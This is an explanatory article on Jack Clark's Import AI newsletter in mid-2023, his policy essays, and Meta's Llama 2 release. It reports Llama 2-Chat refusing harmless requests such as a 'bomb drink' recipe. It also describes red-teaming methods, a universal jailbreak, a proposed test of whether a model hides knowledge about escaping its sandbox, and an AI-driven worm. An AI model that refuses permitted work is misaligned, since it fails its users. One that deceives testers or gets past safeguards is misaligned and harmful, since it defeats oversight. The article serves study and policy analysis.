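# Import AI, July to September 2023: voluntary commitments and Llama 2

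## The newsletter and its author in the summer of 2023

*Import AI* is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research and the policy questions it raises. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since 2016, according to Newsletter Directory's *Import AI*. A typical issue covers a handful of new papers and announcements, gives Clark's opinion of what they could lead to, and ends with a very short science fiction story.

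The issues from July to September 2023 coincided with four events that shaped the later argument over how companies should build and release AI:

- 18 July: Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download.
- 21 July: seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 26 July: four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models.
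- 19 September: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules tying the training and release of stronger models to safety measures.

The first three fell within nine days, and other newsletter writers also noticed the pace. The blogger thezvi covered Llama 2, the White House commitments and a joint industry safety effort in a single issue, *AI #22*, and wrote that events "continue to come fast and furious".

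### Jack Clark

Clark started out as a technology journalist. He says on the newsletter's Substack page that he was "the world's only distributed systems reporter" at The Register, a technology news site, and then the only neural network reporter, at Bloomberg. (Distributed systems are programs that run across many computers at once; neural networks are the kind of software behind modern AI.) He worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2016 to 2020, according to Sizzltek Wiki's *Jack Clark (AI policy expert)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. He began in strategy and communications and became policy director. He then helped found Anthropic and ran its policy work. He moved to a new post there, Head of Public Benefit, in March 2026, according to YesPress' *Jack Clark*.

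By 2023 Clark was also well known in government. *About*, the biography on his website, lists a seat on the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024, and in 2023 he briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI's threats to peace. The newsletter was the public part of this work. He told readers in *Import AI 334* that the rest of his writing consisted of "private memos for my company or interested parties in policy".

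Clark's work at Anthropic gave him a conflict of interest. Anthropic signed the White House commitments, co-founded the Frontier Model Forum and wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it sells access to Claude, a model that competed with Llama 2. Clark did not hide where he worked, and the Substack page names Anthropic, but he was less careful within the issues. In No. 334 he wrote "my company" without naming it. In *Import AI 335* (Clark, 2023) he rated Claude 2 above Llama 2 without mentioning that his company made Claude 2, and in *Import AI 339* (Clark, 2023) he listed Anthropic among the companies that keep their models proprietary, again without mentioning his connection to it. Neither statement was unfair to Meta, but someone who followed a link to one of these issues and had never heard of Clark would not have learned from it that he had a stake in the matter.

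It is hard to tell how many people read the newsletter in the summer of 2023. Clark's biography gives a readership of 70,000 a week, but he wrote it in 2024 or later (it lists positions that ended in 2024), so the number is at best a rough guide to 2023. Newsletter Directory describes the audience as researchers, engineers and people who work in policy. The newsletter was free to read. By the time of *Import AI 320*, some months before the summer, Clark had moved it to Substack, where paying subscribers could comment and see special essays early.

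### Five terms

A language model is a program that produces text. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Five terms for what companies do with such models recur in the documents of 2023.

**Open weights** means that a developer releases a model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that anyone can download, run and modify it, whether or not the licence counts as open source. Clark used different terms for this. In *Import AI 341*, Clark (2023) called the Chinese model Baichuan 2 "open access", while No. 339 used the phrase "open source AI (or, more broadly, openly accessible and free AI)".

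A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model at or beyond the most capable level of its time. That level rises quickly. Baichuan trained its models on 2.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using 1,024 specialised Nvidia chips for a single training run. Clark thought such a system would probably have been at the frontier two or three years earlier, but by September 2023 was interesting mainly to "trainspotters" like himself.

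**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Clark (2023) reported in *Import AI 338* that Meta had built Code Llama, a family of models for programming, and then trained one version on another 100 billion tokens of Python code. On HumanEval, a coding test, the largest general version scored 48.8 and the Python version of the same size scored 53.7; OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 67. Developers also use fine-tuning to stop a model from producing abuse or dangerous advice. Clark (2023) noted in *Import AI 340* that the start-up Adept had released a small model, Persimmon-8B, without this step and had said so publicly.

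**Red-teaming** is a deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully, so that its developers find the faults before or after release.

An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities. The result depends a good deal on how the testers set up the model. No. 335 covers SciBench, a collection of 695 college-level science problems. GPT-4 scored 16.81% in the plain version of the test and 35.80% when testers prompted it to reason step by step and let it use outside software.

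### The issues of the quarter

Clark (2023), in *Import AI 333*, closed the previous quarter on 26 June. The following issues came next.

| No. | Date (2023) | Headline (… marks a cut) | Also in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | 10 July | Better distillation; the UK's AI taskforce; money and AI | Databricks buys MosaicML for $1.3 billion |
| 335 | 31 July | Synth data is a bad AI drug; Facebook changes the internet with LLaMa release; … | Chip design by AI in China; SciBench |
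| 336 | Between 31 July and 21 August | – | – |
| 337 | 21 August | Why I am confused about AI; penguin dataset; … | CyberForce; VisIT-Bench |
| 338 | 28 August | Consciousness and AI; self-improving language models; maps of thought | Code Llama |
| 339 | 5 September | Open source AI culture war; Alibaba's multimodal model; … | Attacks and defences using generative AI; aims of the UK's AI summit |
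| 340 | 18 September | Drone VS human (Drone wins); Adept's small but good AI model; "AI Succession" | A start-up with about 10,000 top-end AI chips |
| 341 | 25 September | Neural nets can smell; technofeudalism via AI; China releases another solid open access model | A Google dataset of some 419 languages |
| 342 | Between 25 September and 9 October | – | – |

The table lacks headlines for Nos. 336 and 342. Clark nearly always published on a Monday, so No. 336 probably came out on 7 or 14 August, and No. 342 on 2 October, just after the quarter ended. Clark's *Import AI 343* (2023) followed on 9 October. "Facebook" in the headline of No. 335 means Meta, which Clark still called by its old name.

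Import AI is a weekly, but it appeared irregularly in this period. No issue came out between 10 and 31 July, when Meta released Llama 2, the companies went to the White House and the Forum began. Clark mentions a newborn child in the closing notes to No. 335, which may be enough to explain the gap. When the newsletter resumed, the July events were between five days and two weeks old. The Responsible Scaling Policy came out the day after No. 340.

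### How Clark builds an issue

No. 337 opens with an essay on why Clark felt confused about AI, which is longer and more personal than his usual material. The rest of the issue follows *Import AI*'s usual format. Every item has a headline, then a teaser between ellipses, then a few short paragraphs with labels such as "Does it work?", and finally a link to the paper.

For the first paper, researchers at the universities of Bristol and Exeter and at BirdLife South Africa strapped cameras to African penguins at a breeding colony and collected 63 underwater videos. They marked the penguins, fish and bubbles in 602 still images from the footage, and labelled another 797 by whether there was a fish in view. They want to spare biologists from searching through hours of film to learn what the birds eat. Clark reports in *Import AI 337* that a standard object-detection program did reasonably well,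 and that a modified version that also tracked movement from frame to frame did substantially better, though it still raised too many false alarms. He seems to have mistaken prey for predators. His headline describes a way of "spotting penguins' predators", and he repeats the point in the text, but the paper's title has "Penguins and their Prey", and the labels he lists include no predator.

The next item, VisIT-Bench, is an evaluation for vision-language models, which take in a picture and a written instruction. It comes from a group that included the Hebrew University, Google Research and the University of Washington. Its 592 queries fall into 70 families, including hazard identification, game playing and art knowledge. One query shows a photograph of a car with lyrics printed on its wheel cover and asks for a catchy country song title based on the advice in them. Each query comes with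 a caption written by a person and a reference answer that GPT-4 generated and a person checked. The researchers compared other models' answers with these references, and the best model, LlamaAdapter-v2, won 27.41% of the time. Clark labelled this "GPT4 is good, other models less so", which overstates it a little, because people had checked the references and GPT-4's raw answers might have done worse.

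Clark was more critical of the scoring. The benchmark can also run automatically, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the researchers had found some evidence that this judge favoured GPT-4's writing more than people did. Clark warned of such "self-deal" in tests that AI systems mark. A model trained on GPT-4's outputs could score higher simply because it writes like GPT-4.

CyberForce, the last research item, is a method for defending networks against attacks that nobody has seen before. It relies on moving target defence, which means that a device keeps changing details an attacker depends on, such as its network address, its system libraries or the file types it permits. The method works as a loop:

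1. A monitoring system watches every device for abnormal behaviour.
2. When a device looks abnormal, a small program on it picks one of the available changes and applies it.
3. If the monitor then finds the device normal again, the program receives a reward; if the device still looks abnormal, it receives a penalty.
4. Over many rounds the program learns which change works against which attack, and the devices pool what they have learned without handing over their private data.

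Learning by reward and penalty is called reinforcement learning. The team, from the universities of Zurich and Murcia and the Swiss defence procurement office, tested the method on ten Raspberry Pis, cheap computers about the size of a bank card. When all ten faced similar attacks, CyberForce trained in a third of the time that earlier centralised methods took and was right more than 98% of the time. The researchers called its accuracy "satisfactory" when the attacks varied, but Clark gave no figure.

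The VisIT-Bench and CyberForce items both end with a paragraph headed "Why this matters", though the penguin item doesn't. This paragraph is the newsletter's signature, where Clark moves from summary to prediction. From VisIT-Bench he went on to predict a world full of AI agents that act on people's behalf, in which "everyone is about to become a manager". From CyberForce's ten Raspberry Pis he went on to predict networks with immune systems. Both predictions went far beyond the work he was summarising. The leading model on VisIT-Bench had lost nearly three quarters of its comparisons, and Clark himself had just written that models did badly on queries with several images. He may have had good grounds for expecting capable agents, but they weren't in the paper he was describing.

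At other times Clark took more care over the step. In No. 334 he covered a DeepMind technique for distillation, the use of a large model to train a smaller and cheaper one, and reasoned from everyday economics that "if stuff gets cheaper, you get more of it". No. 338 covered Reinforced Self-Training, a DeepMind method in which a language model generates its own training data, a second model scores that data, and the first model then trains on the best of it. Clark thought this could replace scarce human time with computer time and so speed up AI development as a whole, but only if a problem that DeepMind had reported could be fixed. After more than one round of generating data, the automatic scores kept rising, but human judges no longer saw matching gains.

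Every issue closes with a story, usually under the heading "Tech Tales", and Clark adds a list of the things that inspired it. In "Prediction Wars", from No. 337, the narrator works for a firm whose forecasting engines have made it rich by doing things like counting cars in satellite pictures of shop car parks. The firm asks the engines how to improve them. They first give the obvious answers, more data and more computing power, but later propose changes that work even though the staff don't understand them. Word gets out, and strangers start sending in questions about how to build their own engines. The firm writes filters to block these questions, but someone has already used a rival's engine to design questions that get through. Soon "a thousand minds lit up around the world", and havoc follows.

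Clark also used the stories to argue against positions close to his own. "Compute Controls", in No. 340, is set in America in 2032, where well-meant rules restrict medical AI to approved companies. A man with a very ill wife hides a home-made supercomputer in his basement and illegally fine-tunes a model on her records. It gives him treatment ideas to take to the doctor, then gently asks whether he would like to hear about end-of-life care. The FBI arrives with a warrant before he can type an answer. Clark listed the "friendly fire" that comes from "overly zealous AI policy proposals" among the story's inspirations.

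## Clark's essays on government testing and on his own confusion

Clark published two long policy essays that summer and was much more confident in the first. In July he told the British government what its new AI team should do first and how many engineers it should hire. In August he wrote that he was confused about most of the big questions in AI policy.

### A plan for the UK taskforce

The Foundation Model Taskforce was a new unit of the British government with a budget of about £100 million, led by the technologist Ian Hogarth. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4.) Clark argued in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* that the taskforce should concentrate on evaluating frontier models. He posted the essay on 5 July and sent it to readers with No. 334 five days later. He was on paternity leave, and warned that Anthropic might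 not share his views.

He ranked his proposals from P0, without which the taskforce would achieve nothing useful, down to P3, which would merely be nice to have.

P0 was the ability to run any leading model and give it any prompt. The taskforce could then check companies' claims about their models, and Clark named Anthropic as one of those companies. It could also find out whether widely available models such as Meta's first LLaMA could be seriously misused, and let government experts examine new models before their release. Clark thought about 90% of this work needed only an API, a connection through which outsiders send prompts to a model on the company's computers. The taskforce would need the weights only where no API existed, for example after a leak.

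P1 was to develop tests for two kinds of risk. One is misuse, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Clark saw that governments, unlike most companies, can compare a model's answers with classified information to judge how dangerous the answers are. The other risk is misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Clark sketched a test for deception in which testers would ask a model about its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it runs in, and about what it would take to break out. They would then look for signs that the model was hiding what it knew. He admitted that this example might turn out to be "wrong/dumb".

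He also warned that testing is hard, comparing it to the scene in *The Simpsons* where Sideshow Bob keeps stepping on rakes. He wrote that in hundreds of conversations, policymakers had assumed that good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed. He thought a taskforce that tried hard and struggled would at least correct that impression.

His other proposals came with reasons for and against:

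| Rank | Proposal | Why do it | Why it ranks lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | Combine existing tests for bias and other social effects | Shows which tests work and could become standards | Universities, think tanks and companies already work on this |
| P2 | Study what makes an evaluation reliable | The taskforce would learn this from its own tests | Depends on P0 and P1; outside scientists might do it better |
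| P2 | Publish an expert review of the field every six months | AI changes quickly | Others do it, including the AI Index, which Clark co-chaired; reports often have little effect |
| P2 | Propose regulations | Being able to measure something makes it easier to regulate | Makes enemies inside government |
| P3 | Award grants | Could fill gaps that the testing reveals | Can waste a lot of time and money |

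Clark's list of jobs for this work came to between 15 and 20 people, most of them engineers, researchers or subject experts. None would need to know how to train a large model. He feared that without such staff a government would believe whatever the industry told it, or produce vague reports.

Clark's plan reflected a worry about power. He expected companies to capture their regulators while building ever stronger systems. He wanted what he called a "public option" for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), by which he meant more say for the public, universities and governments rather than AI run by the state. Governments would first have to be able to test the models themselves.

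On 18 July, the day Meta released Llama 2, he took the same argument to the UN Security Council. According to the record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), he told members that they could not leave AI "solely to private-sector actors". He asked them to think of AI as labour that companies can sell, and that gets cheaper and more capable each year. Whoever sells it, he argued, gains political influence. He said there were no standards "or even best practices" for testing frontier systems, so companies knew far more than the governments that were supposed to hold them to account. The text that Clark (2023) posted in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* calls testing "the most useful thing we can work on", where the UN record has "a useful thing". The White House commitments, announced three days after the speech, also covered outside testing.

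This advice may have suited Anthropic. Tests are easier for a company to accept than licences or limits on what it may build, and Clark told the Council that regulation would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" instead of measurement. But he also told the taskforce to expect heavy lobbying from companies and to guard its independence. The bigger weakness is his confidence in APIs, because a company that runs the model on its own computers decides which version outsiders can test, and when.

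This problem remained in 2026, by which time the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the institute's test of the safeguards on an OpenAI model. After six hours of expert red-teaming, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that would have given users access to the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The government now had the skilled testers Clark had asked for, but the public still had to take OpenAI's word that the problem had been dealt with.

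### Who should build AI, and what safety can justify

Clark opened No. 337, on 21 August, with an essay about his own confusion that offered no plan. He blamed the confusion on the speed of AI development, the fast-moving policy debate and the many newcomers to the field. He thought people were looking at the same facts and reaching completely different conclusions about what to do. He then listed six questions.

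Clark first asked whether AI development should be centralised in a few large organisations or spread across many. Some people who worry about safety want fewer developers, presumably because a handful of companies are easier to watch. Others worry about concentrated power and want more developers. Llama 2 had just made a capable model available to anyone who could download it. Clark did not choose a side in No. 337, but in the preface to his UN remarks he had written that solving safety "may not mean much" if power over AI stayed concentrated, because of how unstable society would become.

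He later found rough evidence that many people feel the same way. In *Import AI 351*, he covered an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who had run nine polls on Twitter. In every one, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it. (Clark called the polls "extremely unscientific", and Buterin's followers are not typical of the public.) Clark still had not settled the question in late 2026, when he wrote in *Import AI 482* about Noeri, a start-up that had raised $110 million to pursue a world of many small, specialised models.

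Next he asked whether safety had become an end that justifies any means. People who are confident that very dangerous AI is coming soon can talk themselves into strict controls on who may develop it, or even into bombing data centres. Such measures follow if the danger is real and near, but otherwise look monstrous. Clark believed that the danger was real. He had often seen AI systems behave in confusing ways, and he considered the methods for understanding and aligning them "juvenile" compared with what the systems could do. But he kept hoping for ways to make AI safer "without making profound sacrifices on access or inclusivity", though he conceded that there might not be any. He returned to the subject in 2025 in *Import AI 410*, with an essay called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", where he wrote that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that AI could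 end the world.

### Distributed training and the control of computing power

The third question is the most technical, and it has aged best. How far could distributed training and cheap fine-tuning go? Distributed training means training one model on computers in different places. Many plans for governing AI depend on nobody being able to do this well, for the following reasons:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange results, so developers put them in one place and connect them with very fast links.
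2. Such clusters are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so few organisations can build them and they are hard to hide.
3. A government can therefore control the frontier by controlling the clusters. It can license them, inspect them or restrict the sale of chips.
4. If developers can train an equally good model on scattered or mismatched machines, they no longer need a large cluster, and inspectors have no obvious place to go.
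5. If they can cheaply fine-tune a model that someone else has released, they can skip the expensive stage altogether.

Clark pointed to three techniques that were weakening the case for control. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and computation. SWARM Parallelism spreads training over machines of different kinds, some of them far apart. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. For a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two smaller blocks, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. They contain 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer.

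Clark accepted that training on computers next to one another would always be more efficient. He thought nobody had much idea how far distributed training could go, but he was clearly worried about it, and he grew more worried over time. Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 400* that "the science of proliferation is coming together before our eyes", listing distributed training alongside distillation.

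Models trained this way have grown. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 409* that the start-up Prime Intellect had released one with 10 billion parameters in December 2024 and had begun training another with 32 billion by April 2025. The headline of Clark's *ImportAI 449*, from March 2026, described a run with 72 billion. In No. 480, Clark called this model, built by a group named Covenant, the largest so far. He did not explain how that fits with the headline of his *Import AI 418* (2025), which mentions a distributed run of 100 billion.

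No. 480 also covers an experiment in which Core Automation, a start-up founded by former senior staff of OpenAI and Google, trained a 32-billion-parameter model at two sites about 9,000 miles apart. The site in the United States had 160 chips, and the site in Asia had 160 chips of a different type. The sites did not need constant contact because they synchronised the model one fragment at a time, spreading the exchanges over every 50 training steps.

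This demonstration is impressive but small. In No. 476 Clark reported that Reflection, another start-up, had used 6,144 chips for the first stage of training its model Beam, about 19 times as many as Core Automation used, and Beam still trailed the best Chinese open-weight models. The same issue covers a project in which three US nuclear weapons laboratories trained models of up to 70 billion parameters together without letting restricted data leave any site. Clark estimated that this work and a related government project were roughly 100 times below frontier scale. So a government that controlled the large clusters would still have influence over the most capable models.

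It would do much less to control models that anyone can already download. In *Import AI 467*, Clark described a prototype computer worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that runs on an open-weight model published in 2025 and small enough to fit on a single chip. The worm breaks into a computer, runs the model on any suitable processor there, and works out how to attack the next machine. Clark put the success rate of a complete attack at about 37%. No company can cut off the worm's access to the model, because it doesn't use anyone's API, and inspecting large clusters wouldn't help either. This is step 5 of the argument above, except that it doesn't require fine-tuning.

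Stricter rules can also push people towards methods that are harder to trace. In No. 351 Clark gave the example of Shoggoth Systems, an anonymous network for sharing AI models, whose developer was known only as "netrunner".

### Progress, order and permission

Clark's fourth question was whether existing techniques were good enough to produce very powerful AI, or whether that would take an unpredictable breakthrough. In the early 2010s, he wrote, researchers clearly needed better designs. By 2023 they had general-purpose language models and knew how to make them more capable by using more computing power. This suggested that existing techniques were good enough, but a new design five times as efficient could still upset everyone's plans, so he left the question open.

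Later evidence mostly favours "good enough", though for a while AI's limited creativity counted against it. In the summer of 2026 Clark covered a test in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They handled the engineering well, but the papers' human authors rejected both attempts for lack of originality. By the autumn he had changed his mind about how much this mattered. In No. 476 he reported that the best model now beat experts at designing and interpreting AI experiments, and he moved his guess for when AI could build its own successors from 2028 to 2027.

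The fifth question was whether anyone can slow or choreograph progress, and Clark was sceptical. He argued in No. 337 that the history of science is full of rebels with strange ideas, so we should perhaps accept that strange people and organisations will lead AI too. He wondered whether the wish for orderly progress was "more like a political aesthetic desire" than a reasoned position. This is the weakest argument in the essay, because governments can still regulate what eccentrics invent, as they did when they decided who could fly aeroplanes and where.

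Finally, he asked how much permission developers need before they permanently change society. Social media and ride-hailing companies had asked for very little, and Silicon Valley still admired them for it. Clark didn't answer the question, and the argument about rebels could support either the companies or their critics. But in his July writings he clearly leaned towards asking permission. He had told the Security Council that powerful AI should be a "shared endeavour" across society.

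### Doubt and commitment

Clark ended the essay uneasy about his own influence. He wrote that frightening things tend to begin with a small group deciding how the world should work, and he knew he belonged to such a group. He didn't think he could avoid the problem by staying silent, because "not voting is still a political action". He asked everyone with power over AI to act with fear, humility and self-doubt. He still thought "something must be done", because powerful systems were spreading with few controls.

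In *Import AI 377*, Clark gave two reasons for expressing his doubts in public. He wanted people to see what he was unsure of, and he was reacting against others in AI policy who made confident statements about things they hadn't thought through. Both are good reasons. He could still commit himself when he had a practical proposal to make, as he did in the taskforce essay.

While Clark was making up his mind, Anthropic, the company he co-founded, was building large proprietary models, which in effect answered several of the six questions. Unlike an outsider's, his indecision about whether AI should be centralised had practical consequences, because a leading AI company carried on with its work in the meantime.

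No. 351, from late 2023, makes this look worse. Clark recalled his earlier essay and said he was still confused, but he now also argued that people in AI greatly overestimate their own power. He thought nearly everything the technology makes possible will happen, given enough time and money. He listed the kinds of influence an individual still has: speeding up a technology, describing what is coming, doing both, or refusing to take part. The list doesn't include slowing the technology down, though he left room for ideas he hadn't thought of. This theory is convenient for Clark, who is helping to build AI, even though he insisted that nobody in the field is a moral bystander.

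Clark differs starkly from MIRI, a research organisation that has worked on AI safety for decades. In 2024 MIRI announced that it wanted to persuade the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". It believes that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone. In No. 377 Clark praised MIRI for its clarity and promised to try to write something "similarly blunt and clear" himself. As Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* (2026) points out, Clark and MIRI both expect AI to transform the world, but they differ on how likely it is to go disastrously wrong.

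Clark had taken a position by June 2026, when he and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that AI might soon be able to build its successors without people. They called for a pause in development, provided that several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, doubted that rivals would agree and noted that Anthropic had filed to go public only a week earlier. Clark also told the BBC, according to MyJoyOnline, that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

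That summer, some 1,337 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow frontier AI development. Clark welcomed their statement and called the task a "giant collective action problem", meaning that each company might prefer everyone to slow down but would lose out by slowing down alone. He used the same phrase in September in an American public radio interview, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026).

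On 17 October Clark gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He said the singularity, a period of scientific progress too fast for humans to keep up with, had begun. In the text he published in No. 477, he called for "unusual and serious rules" for AI companies and said we would need to develop the technology itself "slowly and deliberately". In 2023 he had suspected that wanting to choreograph progress was a matter of taste, but now he wanted to do so himself. He introduced the lecture by saying he was trying to be clear about "my own culpability".

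This commitment is real but conditional, and Anthropic's position has not been entirely consistent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also called for slower progress, but in a sequel on 30 November he described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

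## Meta's release of Llama 2

Clark covered Llama 2 in No. 335, nearly two weeks after Meta released the model. He judged it "easily the most capable" of the language models with freely available weights, but put it behind proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. He wrote that Meta believed a broad release would spread the benefits of AI and make the whole field safer. He called these views controversial but thought it was "great" that Meta had taken a strong stance, because he saw this as the best way to find out whether Meta was right.

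Clark was more worried about what would follow. He compared the internet to an atmosphere and wrote that Meta had just altered its composition. A company that offers its model through an API keeps some control over how people use it, but loses that control once anyone can download the weights. People can then fine-tune the model on any data they like, so the possible misuses go far beyond what the original model could do. He expected the weights to end up on file-sharing networks, and noted that a licence only restrains people who choose to follow it. He predicted "wild and wonderful things" and possibly some surprising misuses, though he stressed that he could be wrong about the misuses.

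Clark also found it curious that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was helping to distribute Llama 2. The company was now sponsoring both a closed approach to AI and a very open one.

### The models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta released each size both as a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and as Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had fine-tuned for conversation. It trained the base models on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, 40% more than it had used for the first LLaMA. Nearly 90% of the text was in English, and none of it came from Meta's own products. The models could process a context of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, at once. Training the largest model took 1.7 million hours of chip time, or about 196 years on a single Nvidia A100.

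Meta's results support Clark's ranking as far as they go. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9, while the largest first-generation LLaMA scored 63.4 and Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, scored 55.4. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on knowledge and school mathematics but was far behind on programming:

| Test | Llama 2 (70 billion) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
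|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Meta did not include Claude 2 in this comparison, so its figures can't confirm what Clark wrote about his own company's model.

### How Meta tuned the chat models

Meta turned the base models into chat models in three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Paid annotators wrote prompts and good answers to them, and Meta trained the model to produce answers like these. It discarded millions of examples from outside datasets because a smaller number of careful ones worked better, and stopped at 27,540.
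2. **Reward modelling.** Annotators wrote more prompts, compared two answers to each and chose the better one. Meta collected over 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train reward models, which give any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The chat model wrote answers, the reward models scored them, and Meta trained the chat model to produce more answers like those with high scores.

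The second step relies on a short formula. If *c* is the score of the answer that the annotator chose and *r* is the score of the rejected one, the reward model learns by reducing

loss = −log σ(*c* − *r* − *m*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose *m* is zero. If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13. The reward model therefore learns to put the chosen answer on top. Meta added the margin *m*, which is larger when the annotator strongly preferred one answer, so that the reward model has to separate those two answers by more.

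Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict. One version of the chat model clearly explained how a Ponzi scheme works, and its answer scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. When a user asked how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, the model refused, and its refusal scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

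The third step went through five versions. For the first four, Meta had its largest model write several answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned on the answer with the highest score. It also trained the smaller models on the larger model's best answers. For the final version, Meta added PPO, a standard method that adjusts the model in small steps based on the scores its answers receive. Annotators supplied new comparisons throughout, because a reward model becomes unreliable when the chat model's answers differ from those the reward model was trained on. The third version got worse at rhyming, apparently because Meta had trained it only on answers from the second, and Meta fixed this by bringing back good answers from all the earlier versions.

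Meta trained the safety reward model partly on comparisons that Anthropic, Clark's company, had published. It also used context distillation, a technique from a 2021 Anthropic paper that Clark co-authored. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collected the model's safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Clark mentioned neither connection in No. 335.

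Meta also asked people to compare the chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. The largest version won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%, so the two were about level. But the prompts included no programming or reasoning, and Llama 2 had done worst on programming in the standard tests.

### Safety testing and refusals

More than 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming, including experts in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They tried to get harmful answers through such means as hypothetical questions, misspelled words and long conversations. Early versions of the model would often write a song or a poem on a subject they had refused to discuss directly. Meta used the findings for further training, then had the testers try again. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta also tested whether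 the models could help people make weapons, and described its findings as "marginal".

For a final check, Meta collected about 2,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them rated it 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than the other models overall, and about 4% of the 34-billion-parameter version's answers were violations. Meta warned that the results probably favoured its own models, because the raters applied standards like those it had used in training.

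Meta had trained this 34-billion-parameter model alongside the others but did not release it in July. Touvron and colleagues explain in a footnote that they had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Meta deserves credit for delaying a finished product for this reason. Size can't have been the problem, since Meta released a model twice as large.

The base models are harder to defend on safety grounds. Meta left toxic text in their training data, partly so that developers could use the models to detect hate speech, and relied on fine-tuning to make the chat versions safe. On ToxiGen, a test designed to draw out hateful statements about minorities, the largest base model gave toxic answers 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Meta told developers to do significant safety tuning before using a base model in a product, but could not enforce this.

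The opposite complaint, that Llama 2-Chat refused harmless requests, was common. In Meta's tests, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, or eight in all. But on 210 harmless prompts that Meta wrote to include alarming words, the rate of false refusals ranged from 15% to 27%, rising as Meta added more safety data. The model wouldn't explain how to make a "bomb drink" for a party, and when asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, it offered advice about drug addiction.

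Both sets of figures can be right. People seldom use such words in everyday requests, but a crime novelist, or a programmer who wants to "kill" a frozen program, uses them often. Meta conceded that its safety tuning sometimes went too far. Excessive caution also weakens safety in an open-weight model, because it gives people with innocent aims a reason to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

### The licence

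Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let anyone use, modify and redistribute Llama 2 for free, including in commercial products, with some conditions. A company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) noted that this seemed to exclude a few of Meta's social media rivals, such as Snapchat, which had reached 750 million. The limit applied only to user numbers in the month before Llama 2 came out, so a company that passed it later could keep using the model under the same licence.

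The licence also forbids people to use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, for example by producing training data for a competitor, though developers can build on Llama 2 itself. A separate policy bans many uses, including fraud, spam, military work and operating critical infrastructure.

Meta called all this open source, but the Open Source Initiative disagreed in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. The organisation maintains the usual definition of the term, which doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against any person, group or field of work. The 700-million rule breaks the first condition and the list of banned uses breaks the second. The Initiative argues that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Linux, for example, is a free operating system that ended up in medical devices and rockets. The Initiative had no objection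 to Meta protecting itself from competitors, as long as Meta didn't call the result open source. Meta kept using the term, and about a year later the Initiative complained in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences failed in the same way.

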